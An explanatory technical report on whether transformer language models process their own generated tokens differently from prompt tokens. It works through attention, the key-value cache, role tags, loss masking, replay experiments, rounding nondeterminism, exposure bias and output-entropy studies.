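# Whether Language Models Process Their Own Generated Tokens Differently from Prompt Tokens

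## How a language model reads and writes tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this computation. Each time, software draws one piece at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The text therefore contains both what users, developers and tools supplied and what the network produced. Researchers disagree over whether the network processes the two differently, and those who think it does disagree over what the difference depends on. The question matters in practice because developers often write the opening of a model's reply themselves, for training or for safety tests. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour after such an insertion "is not the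 same as its natural behavior".

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A short exchange can illustrate how this design works. A user types "Which pet should I get?" and the model replies "Get a dog."

### From tokens to probabilities

The network works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The question is about six tokens long. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to Krishnamurthy's *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), but some are larger. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two models whose weights the company has published.

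Each token first turns into a vector, a list of numbers that the network looks up in a table. A stack of layers then revises the vector, and its value at one token position in one layer is a hidden state. In gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two models, a hidden state has 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers, so the six tokens of the question give rise to 216 hidden states before any reply exists. In slightly simplified form, Krishnamurthy's rule for a layer is

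h(ℓ, t) = g( h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

where ℓ counts layers and t counts positions. A hidden state depends on the layer below, at its own position and at earlier ones, and on nothing that comes later.

Attention is the part of a layer that fetches information from other positions. The layer computes a query vector for the current position, and every position up to and including that one has a key vector and a value vector. The layer multiplies the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. At the word "a" in the reply, the weights can favour "pet" in the question, which brings information about the topic to the position that predicts the next word. Models differ in how far back their layers can attend. In gpt-oss, every other layer covers only the last 128 tokens.

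The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose that after "Get a" the probabilities are 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for "rabbit". The network's computation ends there. Software outside the network then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it would pick something other than "dog" about three times in ten. Users can make the probabilities more or less even by setting the temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "dog" to 0.91, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.52.

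### Surprise and output entropy

The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, −ln p, and its unit is the nat. In the example "dog" has a surprise of 0.36 nats, "cat" 1.61 and "rabbit" 2.30. Output entropy is the average of these surprises, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80 nats

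Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it arrives. Surprise can be calculated only once the token is known, and the calculation is the same whether the model generated the token or a person typed it. If the user had written "Get a dog" in the same place, "dog" would still have a surprise of 0.36 nats, so low surprise on a single token doesn't prove where the token came from.

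G. and Lindsey note that when a model samples its own text, the expected surprise equals the entropy. This is true only if the tokens are sampled from the same probabilities used to measure surprise. If the model samples at temperature 0.5 but surprise is still measured against the original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average surprise is 0.49 nats instead of 0.80. A comparison between a model's text and other people's text therefore depends partly on the sampling temperature, which is not part of the network. G. and Lindsey also report that a surprising token tends to raise the entropy of the next prediction. The view that differences in processing come from the text itself relies on this effect.

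### The prompt pass, the cache and decoding

All of the question's tokens are available when it arrives, so the network can process them in parallel, either all at once or in chunks. This prompt pass doesn't involve drawing new tokens, but as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) points out, the network still has to compute keys and values for every prompt token in every layer, because later tokens will attend to them. Software stores these keys and values in the key-value cache. They remain valid because no later token can change an earlier state, which Krishnamurthy derives from the rule that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The cache takes a lot of memory. In *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, Li, Wang and Chen (2026) calculate that a typical model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt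 of 131,072 tokens.

The prompt pass ends with probabilities for the first token of the reply, and decoding then proceeds one token at a time. Suppose the first token drawn is "Get". It has no hidden states yet, only an ID number in the vocabulary. The next step looks up the token's vector and passes it through the layers, where attention compares its queries with the keys of all earlier positions. This step adds one key and one value per layer to the cache and produces probabilities for the following token. Repeating the process yields "a", "dog", a full stop and a special token that ends the turn, at which point the software stops. The network therefore processes each word of its reply one step after the word is drawn.

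Each step passes the sampled token and the cache to the next. Li and colleagues describe a cache that holds entries from both the prompt and the reply, and each new query attends to both. Krishnamurthy writes that the prompt "has no special status once generation starts". This is the starting point for the view that the same tokens in the same order must give the same states, whether they were in the prompt or generated by the model.

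Engineers usually call the prompt pass "prefill", but the word also means text that someone else places in the model's turn for the model to continue. From here on, this report uses it only in the second sense.

### Role tags and assistant training

A bare sequence of tokens does not show who wrote what, so chat software adds role tags, special tokens that mark whose turn each stretch of text belongs to. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, stresses that a tagged chat is still one sequence for the model to continue. In its example, the software puts tags around the user's question and then adds a tag that opens the assistant's turn. Without that opening tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Developers can also prefill the start of the assistant's reply by placing text right after the opening tag. To get structured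 data, for instance, they can write the first few characters of a record and let the model continue.

Formats differ between models, even between two that share a starting point, and a model performs far worse with the wrong tags. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, the models prioritize them in that order, so the assistant's earlier words rank below the user's. The outermost tags don't always identify who wrote the text inside them. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on open models from Swiss public institutions, includes a sample conversation in which a weather tool's reading of 18 degrees in Bern appears inside the assistant's turn, within its own tags. The released models do not yet produce that layout.

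Training gives the tags their effect. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict every next token across a huge body of text. A post-trained model is the same network after further training as an assistant. Apertus 1.5 went through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then training on preferences between replies. Xu and colleagues released the model after each stage, as the OLMo developers did with theirs, so researchers can look for the stage at which an internal change first appears. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training alters, does this for both model families.

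Supervised fine-tuning usually counts only the assistant's tokens in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is a sum of the tokens' surprises, and *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each surprise by one if the token falls between the assistant's tag and the next user's tag, and by zero otherwise. "Get a dog." therefore counts, and "Which pet should I get?" does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also gives zero weight to tool output and retrieved passages in the middle of a model's work. But *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) counts the user's instructions as well, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes adjustable weights for prompt and reply in place of the conventional zero and one.

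The network still computes hidden states for tokens with a weight of zero, and the scored tokens that follow attend to them, so training also shapes how the network reads a question. But training does not push the network to predict the question well. G. and Lindsey see this as a break in symmetry between the assistant and every other speaker.

The scored tokens need not come from the model being trained, so a model can learn to continue the assistant's turn from a great deal of text it never wrote. For example, Xu and colleagues had other models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, write reasoning passages for their supervised data. Such text is off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not sample it in the given context. Reinforcement learning typically uses on-policy text, which the model samples itself in that context.

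### Reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, that learns to predict some property from that state. To build one for authorship, a researcher might collect hidden states from one layer at thousands of positions, half in text from the model and half in text from people, then fit the weights on most of them and test the probe on the rest. A good score means that the property, or something correlated with it, can be recovered from the state, but not that the network uses it. G. and Lindsey averaged hidden states in groups instead of training a classifier, and found an orderly trace of output entropy inside a Llama model. But when they pushed the states along that trace, the entropy barely changed.

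Activation patching tests whether a model's later computation uses the information in particular internal states. The researcher runs the model on "Which pet should I get?" and on "Which tool should I get?" and saves the internal states from both runs. In a third run, the researcher repeats the question about pets but replaces the states at "pet" with the saved states at "tool". If the reply changes to "Get a hammer.", the states from "tool" carried the topic and later computation relied on them. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that positions line up. Researchers can also patch the key-value cache. G. and Lindsey overwrite the cached keys and values at the user's tokens after the model has finished its reply, so the change can affect only what the model writes next.

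### Three senses of "own"

Calling "Get a dog." the model's own text can mean that the model produced these tokens in this run, that the tokens are on-policy (distributed as the model's output would be in this context), or that they appear in the model's turn. An ordinary reply meets all three conditions, but the same sentence can also enter the model's input in other ways and may then not meet them all.

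| How "Get a dog." gets into the text | Produced in this run | On-policy | In the model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model samples it as its reply | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone saves that reply and inserts it after the same question in a new conversation | no | yes | yes |
| A person makes it up and inserts it as the reply | no | no | yes |
| The opening tag is missing, and the model adds it to the user's message | yes | yes | no |
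| The model sampled it after some reasoning, which software has since deleted | yes | not necessarily | yes |

Developers routinely delete a model's earlier reasoning from conversations. For example, OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning from past assistant turns in gpt-oss conversations. An answer that the model was nearly certain to write after a page of reasoning may then directly follow the question, where the model would have been less likely to write it.

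Whether text is on-policy depends on its source, which can't be identified from a single string. A person who makes up "Get a dog." has not sampled from the model, but the model could have produced the same tokens. The difference would show only over many conversations. If the person picked "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" equally often, the model's average surprise at that word would be 1.42 nats, compared with 0.80 nats for its own samples at temperature 1.

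The views differ over which of these senses matters. One view is that there is no difference, and that producing a token leaves no trace beyond the token itself. A second view attributes the difference to whether the text is on-policy, meaning text the model was likely to write, and a third to whose turn the text is in. A fourth view attributes it to a comparison with what the model was about to write. This also involves the model's likely output, but specifically a plan the network formed before the reply began.

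## The view that there is no difference: the same tokens give the same states

If someone feeds a model's reply back to it after the same prompt, the network receives the same tokens it had when it wrote the reply. On this view, it must therefore compute the same hidden states. Generation adds only a random draw, and its result is the token itself.

### The argument

Krishnamurthy's rule gives each hidden state in terms of the layer below, down to the vectors that the network looks up for the tokens. Substituting the rule into itself, layer by layer, leaves only tokens on the right-hand side:

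h(ℓ, t) = F(ℓ, x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to position t, and F is a fixed function once training has ended. Generating the next token takes one more step:

xₜ₊₁ = S(pₜ, r)

The sampling software S uses pₜ, the probabilities the network computed at position t, and a random number r to choose the next token. Because r does not appear in F, it can affect later hidden states only by changing that token. Two runs can therefore produce "Get a dog." with different random numbers, or even at different temperatures, and still have the same states throughout.

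Each decoding step reads the key-value cache as well as the newest token. The cached keys and values are computed from hidden states at earlier positions, which are determined by the earlier tokens, so processing the same tokens as a prompt builds the same cache.

The argument is strongest if the second run also goes one token at a time. Suppose the software repeats the decoding loop but replaces each token it samples with the recorded one. At each step the network receives the same token ID and the same cache as in the first run, so nothing it receives could distinguish writing in the first run from reading in the second.

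A toy network with two layers shows why a parallel pass gives the same result as generating tokens one at a time. Each hidden state is a single number, and each layer adds the average of the numbers at that position and all earlier ones, which is attention with equal weights. The lookup table gives 1 for "Get", 2 for "a" and 6 for "dog". A developer supplies "Get" as the prompt, and the software samples "a" and then "dog".

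| Token | Source | Lookup table | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get | prompt | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| a | drawn | 2 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 + 2.75 = 6.25 |
| dog | drawn | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 + 4.83 = 13.83 |

Decoding fills in these numbers one row at a time, because the software cannot sample "dog" until the row for "a" is complete. If the developer supplies all three tokens as a prompt, the network fills in one column at a time. Every cell has the same inputs either way. If the software had sampled "cat", which has a 5 in the lookup table, the first layer would have given 7.67 in the third row, and the first two rows would not have changed.

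In *LLMs are weirder than you think*, an essay from the think tank Rethink Priorities, Shiller argues that a language model makes no computational distinction between text it reads and text it produces. Shiller holds that nothing in the network's computation reflects whether it is working in parallel or in sequence, and that at any given token the model cannot determine whether it is partway through a user's message or extending the conversation itself.

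### Comparing saved states with replayed ones

Anyone who has a model's weights can test the equivalence. They save the hidden states while the model decodes a reply, then perform an exact replay by feeding back the same prompt and generated tokens in the same order and format. They compare the two sets of states position by position, leaving out the last token because decoding stops once it is sampled and never computes its states.

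*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this test to check companies that run open models for customers. Such a company could secretly use a cheaper model, lower the numerical precision or add instructions. The company saves a compact record of hidden states during generation, and a verifier recomputes the states in one pass and checks them against the record. This can work only if an honest company's states are nearly the same when recomputed.

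The researchers generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models. After every 32 tokens, they recorded the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's hidden state. They then compared exponents, the part of each stored number that gives its rough size as a power of two. With the same model and prompt, the worst replay had between 12 and 28 mismatched exponents out of 128, depending on the hardware and the attention software. When the prompt used for generation had included an extra three-word instruction to praise tacos, even the closest replay had 67 mismatches. With a different model, every replay had at least 125.

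Most replays matched the original run much more closely than the worst ones did. Ong and colleagues also compared hidden states at the 2,048th generated token in 2,000 conversations with the Llama model. The exponent was the same in both runs for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state and for 91.5% of all 4,096. The largest discrepancies were mostly among the smallest numbers, where two quantities can cancel to exactly zero in one run and leave a tiny remainder in the other.

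If the argument held exactly, there would be no mismatches. Ong and colleagues attribute the ones they found to rounding, and their results at higher precision support this. With 16 bits per number in both runs, the worst case was 16 mismatched exponents, and with 32 bits it was 1. If generation itself changed the states, there is no obvious reason why storing more digits would remove the difference. Still, a small but consistent difference could have gone unnoticed, since the method checks only the largest numbers in one layer and allows up to 38 mismatches.

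Ong and colleagues also point out that a company can cheat by generating all the tokens with a small, cheap model and then running the large model over the finished text to compute its hidden states. The record passes verification even though the large model chose none of the tokens. The no-difference view predicts this, because F's input includes the tokens but not which model chose them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning project that used TOPLOC to check text from untrusted computers. Its verifiers check the sampling separately from the computation, and they can audit a batch up to 100 times faster than it was generated because they process its tokens in parallel.

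Research on model internals also relies on this equivalence. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, analyzed more than 25,000 written chains of reasoning from two Llama models to see how hidden states change as a model reasons. Anderson first had the model generate up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable one, then ran the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass to get the final-layer states. These states show how the model's states changed during generation only if they match the ones computed at that time. The final state, which Anderson tries to predict from the starting state, is a special case because decoding normally doesn't compute the state at the last token.

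### Rounding and batch size

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Computing a hidden state involves many sums, and software often groups their terms differently in the prompt pass and in decoding. Suppose attention processes positions in blocks of 32. A prompt pass over 128 tokens then takes four blocks. If 80 of the positions are already cached and 48 are new, some software processes the two groups separately, using three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. The terms are the same, but the partial sums and their rounding differ. Decoding also tends to leave much of a chip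 idle, so software may split one long sum among several processor cores, which changes the grouping again.

The grouping also changes between two runs of the same kind. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can determine how the server divides up the sums. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

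Those texts drifted apart because each run continued from its own altered words. This cannot happen in an exact replay, where the tokens are fixed. Rounding errors can still build up through the cache. Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grow moderately toward the end of a long reply.

Reinforcement learning provides a stricter test of whether rounding explains the whole mismatch. One program samples replies, and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens so that training can adjust the weights. Thinking Machines measured the gap between the two programs as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In a run with ordinary software and a statistical correction for the mismatch, the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. When the two programs' results matched to the last bit, it was zero throughout. The measurement covers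 only output probabilities, so it would miss a difference in hidden states that never affected the output, but such a difference could not influence anything the model writes.

Even small rounding errors can cause harm. In a third run, which had neither the correction nor the identical software, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Rounding can also mislead studies of hidden states. If a researcher trains a probe on states saved during decoding for the model's own text and states from a prompt pass for other text, the probe could learn to recognize the software's rounding patterns. Taking both sets of states from a prompt pass avoids this problem. The network itself has had little opportunity to learn such patterns, because the pass that adjusts its weights processes finished text in parallel.

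### Changes to the input or the computation

Other mismatches would remain even with perfect arithmetic, because the replay has a different input or performs a different computation. Some of these mismatches can be far larger than rounding errors.

| Mismatch | Type | How to restore the original states |
|---|---|---|
| Additions in a different order | numerical noise | Fix the order, or shrink the error with more precise numbers |
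| Compressed cache | change of computation | Replay one token at a time with the same compression |
| Reply split into different tokens | change of input | Save the token IDs instead of the text |
| Reasoning deleted from an earlier turn | change of input | Put the reasoning back |
| Steering during generation only | change of computation | Apply the same vectors at the same positions |
| Hidden vectors fed back instead of tokens | change of input | Save the vectors, or repeat the steps that produced them |

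Companies compress the key-value cache to save memory. Storing each key and value with fewer bits adds an error much like rounding. Some methods also discard the entries for certain positions, so later tokens can no longer attend to them. During decoding, the network might then process "dog" without access to "pet" in the question, but a replay with a full cache would restore that access. Ong and colleagues did not test whether their method can detect compression.

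Differences in tokenization are easy to overlook because the text looks the same on the screen. A vocabulary might contain "rabbit" as one token and also "rab" and "bit" as separate tokens. The tokenizer would normally choose the single token, but a model can generate the two parts in succession. If a researcher saves the reply as text and tokenizes it again, one token replaces two, and every later token shifts one position earlier. Chat software may also trim a space or a line break at the end of a reply.

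The routine deletion of earlier reasoning changes the states even in ordinary conversations. If a model reasons before answering "Get a dog." and the user replies "Why not a cat?", the network processes "Get a dog." again without that reasoning. Its states at these words will differ from those it computed while writing them, even though the model, the words and the speaker are the same. A researcher who compared the two could easily mistake the effect of the missing reasoning for a difference between writing and reading.

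Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs to push its output in some direction, as in experiments that inject a concept. The keys and values computed during steering stay in the cache after it stops, and later tokens still attend to them. The cache then holds information that is absent from the text, so rerunning the model on the tokens alone would lose it.

The clearest exception is a model that reasons without words. In an ordinary transformer, only the ID of the sampled token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. For gpt-oss-120b, that ID carries at most 17.6 bits per step, while a hidden state contains 2,880 numbers. Some experimental models skip sampling while they reason and feed the hidden vector itself back in as the next input, so the visible text no longer determines the states. If a person typed the same answer after the same question,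 the network would have the answer's tokens but none of the vectors that preceded them. Rerunning the reasoning from the prompt could recreate the vectors, but only one after another, because each depends on the one before. The function F would need these vectors among its inputs, and generation could leave information in the network's states that isn't in the transcript.

### From equal states to equal treatment

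For an ordinary transformer, the argument and the measurements both support the conclusion that the network's states don't depend on whether the model produced the tokens in the current run. If someone saves a reply and inserts it after the same question in a new conversation, the network computes the same states as when it first wrote the reply, apart from rounding errors. A probe could tell the reply from its exact replay only by those errors.

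But F can still return different states for different text, and the tokens can be evidence of who wrote them. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "rabbit" 0.1, wrote half of a set of replies, and the person who is equally likely to pick any of the three animals wrote the other half. A reply with "dog" is then 2.1 times as likely to be the model's as the person's, and one with "rabbit" is 3.3 times as likely to be the person's as the model's. A network could in principle compute these odds from the tokens alone, and a longer text would provide more evidence.

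Shiller accepts much of this. When a reader objected that models can often pick out their own lines in a transcript, Shiller replied that the models may go by how the text reads, but could not tell their own output from text that resembled it closely enough. In the essay, Shiller also allows that a model could compare its earlier predictions with the tokens that followed. Exact replay reproduces those predictions, so this comparison is compatible with the equivalence.

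Shiller goes further and claims that a model treats text in the user's turn exactly as it treats text in its own, even if it represents the two speakers differently. Shiller concludes that if a model could feel discomfort while writing a distressed reply, it would plausibly feel the same when reading similar words from a user. The equivalence does not support this conclusion, because moving a reply into the user's turn changes the role tags around it. Role tags are tokens, so F has a different input and may return different states.

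## The view that the text makes the difference: a model's own output surprises it less

An exact replay of a model's output gives the same hidden states, but most of the text a model receives is not a replay. On this view, the network processes its own output differently only because that output was sampled from its own probabilities, which makes it easier for the model to predict than other writers' text. Equally predictable text from another source would have the same effect.

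### Average surprise for different writers

Suppose a second model also answers "Which pet should I get?" It writes "dog" with probability 0.2, "cat" with 0.3 and "rabbit" with 0.5. Call these probabilities q. The first model's probabilities p are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When the first model processes the second model's replies, its average surprise at the animal is

−Σ q ln p = 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.71 nats

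The surprises come from p, but the weights come from q, because the writer determines how often each word appears. Adding and subtracting Σ q ln q splits this average, known as the cross-entropy, into two parts:

−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q/p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the writer's entropy, measures how varied the writer's choices are and is 1.03 nats here. KL(q‖p), the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, is positive whenever they differ and is 0.68 nats here. If the first model wrote the replies itself, q would equal p, so the divergence would be zero and the average surprise would fall to H(p), or 0.80 nats.

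The formula also holds for long texts if p and q stand for the probabilities of whole token sequences. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) divide by the length to get an average per word, which is what pretraining reduces.

| Writer of the replies | Average surprise for the first model | Average surprise for the second model |
|---|---|---|
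| First model | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Second model | 1.71 | 1.03 |

Each model here has a lower average surprise on its own replies. Part of this pattern is mathematically necessary. For any two different models that sample at temperature 1, the total average surprise on each other's text must be higher than the total on their own text. The difference is the sum of the two KL divergences, about 1.3 nats here. This would happen whether or not either model represented who wrote the text.

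Under the formula, a model's own text is certain to have the lowest average surprise only when the other writers' entropy is at least as high as the model's. A person who always writes "dog", for example, has an entropy of zero, and the first model's surprise at that person's replies is 0.36 nats, less than half its average for its own.

Temperature complicates the comparison because sampling at any temperature other than 1 means using a different q. A low temperature reduces the first model's average surprise at its own replies, as in the earlier example, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.09 nats. If a person picked "dog" 60% of the time and each of the other animals 20% of the time, the model's average surprise at those replies would be 1.00 nats, so they would be slightly more predictable to the model than its own replies at temperature 2.

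### Exposure bias

Early researchers had the opposite worry, that models would handle their own text badly. During pretraining, a model always receives real text, even where it would have predicted another word, but during generation it receives the words it sampled, including any mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch "exposure bias" and argued that errors would quickly accumulate.

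A few months earlier, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had proposed a remedy. At each position in training, the software randomly picks either the real word or the network's own prediction as the next input, favoring real words at first and predictions later. For image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Training only on the network's own predictions lowered the score to 11.2. Using random words instead of predictions gave 29.2, so some of the gain came from training on damaged input of any kind.

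Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in scheduled sampling. The training target is still the next word of the real text, whatever the network has written so far. If the real reply is "Get a small dog" and the network has produced "Get a dog", training pushes it to write "dog" again. Huszár (2015) also questioned the method in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, credit him with pointing out that scheduled sampling may not produce the correct model even with unlimited data.

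Lamb and colleagues worked directly on the hidden states of recurrent networks, which pass a state from each step to the next and have no attention over earlier positions. They trained a separate network, the discriminator, to tell from these states whether the recurrent network was receiving real data or its own output. They trained the recurrent network both to predict the data and to make the discriminator fail.

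Without this extra training, the two sets of states occupied clearly separate regions by step 500 in a vocal synthesis task. Professor Forcing reduced the average distance between them from 22.8 to 16.4. The benefit on text was small. Average surprise on a standard news corpus fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, with no improvement when the network predicted whole words.

The network's input was real data in one mode and its own output in the other. The discriminator could rely on that difference, so the separate regions don't show that hidden states reveal whether a network is generating. Feeding the network's output back in as if it were real data would have produced the same states as free running, since a recurrent state also depends only on the inputs so far.

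Researchers later disagreed about how serious exposure bias was. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a transformer continue Wikipedia articles after an opening of 20 to 60 tokens, either taken from the article or written by the model. The continuations had almost the same quality either way. The ratio of their BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 and did not grow with the length of the opening. Shuffling the words of the real opening raised the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the test could detect a damaged opening.

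Braverman and colleagues, however, found that GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had higher average surprise on its own long generations than on real text. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of average surprise and roughly the number of plausible next words, was 61.2 on its own generations (4.11 nats of average surprise) and 23.7 on real text (3.17 nats).

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same problem in newer base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution and let it write up to 1,024 more. Average surprise stayed level or fell slightly along the human continuation but rose along the models' own continuations, so the gap widened with length. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes samples a rare token it has hardly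 seen in training, and that its later predictions then get worse. Larger models were hardly better on prose. The researchers estimate that reducing the gap tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

The claim that a model's own output surprises it less is therefore false for long text from a base model sampled at temperature 1. Chat assistants rarely meet these conditions, because software often lowers the temperature or excludes improbable tokens, and post-training changes the probabilities themselves. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of models' own text and raised their surprise at human text. In the largest tuned models, average surprise on their own text fell below that on human text.

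### Five models and one another's answers

G. and Lindsey compared five post-trained models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. The models answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each model then processed all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey averaged each model's output entropy over the tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The chance of this would have been 1 in 3,125 if the five rankings had been random and independent.

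Each of the five models was tested on every set of answers and had its lowest entropy on its own. A difference in how predictable the answers are would not explain this. If Llama wrote very predictable prose, for example, its answers would give the lowest entropy in all five models.

The result concerns output entropy, so the formula for average surprise does not guarantee it. In the pet example, the first model's entropy before the animal is 0.80 nats whichever of the two models supplies the next word. A difference in entropy can only come from the effect of earlier words on later predictions, so the models must have responded in some way to what they had already processed.

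The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text depended strongly on model size. G. and Lindsey tested 11 models in four size classes, comparing each model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on answers from the five large models. At about 2 billion parameters there was essentially no gap, and a model's own answers sometimes gave slightly higher entropy. At about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token higher on other models' text, or roughly 10% to 50% more plausible next tokens. The two smallest models' answers were compared with those of models more than ten times their size, which might have been easier to predict for reasons unrelated to authorship. Comparing small models only with each other would separate the effect of a model's own size from the effect of the size of the models that wrote the other answers.

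G. and Lindsey also gave the five sets of answers to the base version of Llama and found no advantage for Llama's text, but the post-trained version had written that text, not the base model. They also tested an OLMo base model on its own output and found essentially no gap. The formula gives a reason to expect this. A base model's samples are varied, so their entropy, H(p), is high, while post-trained models write with low entropy. A base model's own text may therefore be no easier for it to predict than a chat assistant's, even though the KL divergence is zero for its own text.

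Two other figures in the paper are larger than this gap and easy to confuse with it. Llama's median output entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. These texts also differ in format, subject and style, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of authorship. The paper's abstract also describes on-policy entropy as "3-4× lower" than off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes". That figure cannot apply to the comparison between models at every size, because at 2 billion parameters a model's own text and other text gave about the same entropy.

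### From surprise to output entropy

To see how earlier words affect later entropy, G. and Lindsey changed one token at a time. They gave Llama a fixed context, recorded its entropy H, appended one possible next token with surprise S, and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens at 20 levels of probability. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

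The left-hand side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, meaning how much more surprising the token was than the model expected on average. The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to that excess, and the intercept β is the relative change after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

The slope was similar for post-trained Llama on chat prompts, post-trained Llama on web text without role tags, and base Llama on the same web text. The intercept was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative on chat prompts. To apply this to the pet example, we can use a made-up slope of 0.1 and a made-up intercept of either 0 or −0.2.

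| Text after "Get a" | Relative excess surprise | Change in entropy, β = 0 | Change in entropy, β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −0.56 | −6% | −26% |
| cat | 1.01 | +10% | −10% |
| rabbit | 1.87 | +19% | −1% |
| Average for the first model's own replies | 0 | 0% | −20% |
| Average for the second model's replies | 1.13 | +11% | −9% |

The two averages are 11 percentage points apart with either intercept. A negative intercept lowers entropy after every token, whoever wrote it, so it cannot by itself explain why a model has lower entropy on its own text than on other text in the same format. The slope can explain this difference if the other text is more surprising. The effect could build up over many tokens, because lower entropy makes the next samples less surprising in absolute terms. G. and Lindsey suggest such a cascade as one way post-training might create the gap.

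Chat formatting may not explain the entire intercept. In the chat condition, the appended token was always the first token of a reply, and the first word of an answer may determine more of what follows than a typical word in a web page does. Appending tokens in the middle of replies would test this.

The base model's behavior during generation is consistent with the slope. At temperature 1, its sampled tokens were on average as surprising as expected, and its entropy stayed about flat as it wrote. Entropy fell at low temperatures and rose at a high one. Cao and colleagues, however, found that entropy rose at temperature 1. They averaged over 5,000 samples for each model and type of text, whereas G. and Lindsey used 20 continuations per temperature, so G. and Lindsey could more easily have missed a slow rise.

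A straight-line fit does not show what inside the network causes the change, so G. and Lindsey sorted hidden states by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each group. They then steered the model toward one of these averages in layers 0 to 39. Output entropy rose when they steered toward the high-surprise groups and fell when they steered toward the low-surprise groups. The size of the change in entropy roughly matched the difference in surprise between the groups.

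By contrast, steering toward averages for output entropy changed the entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat prompts and 0.06 on web text, although the groups spanned 0.93 nats. The fitted slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, where full control would give a slope near 1. The two experiments were not perfectly matched. Steering for entropy covered layers 4 to 20 and had a weaker effect even though its push was three times as large relative to the distance between groups.

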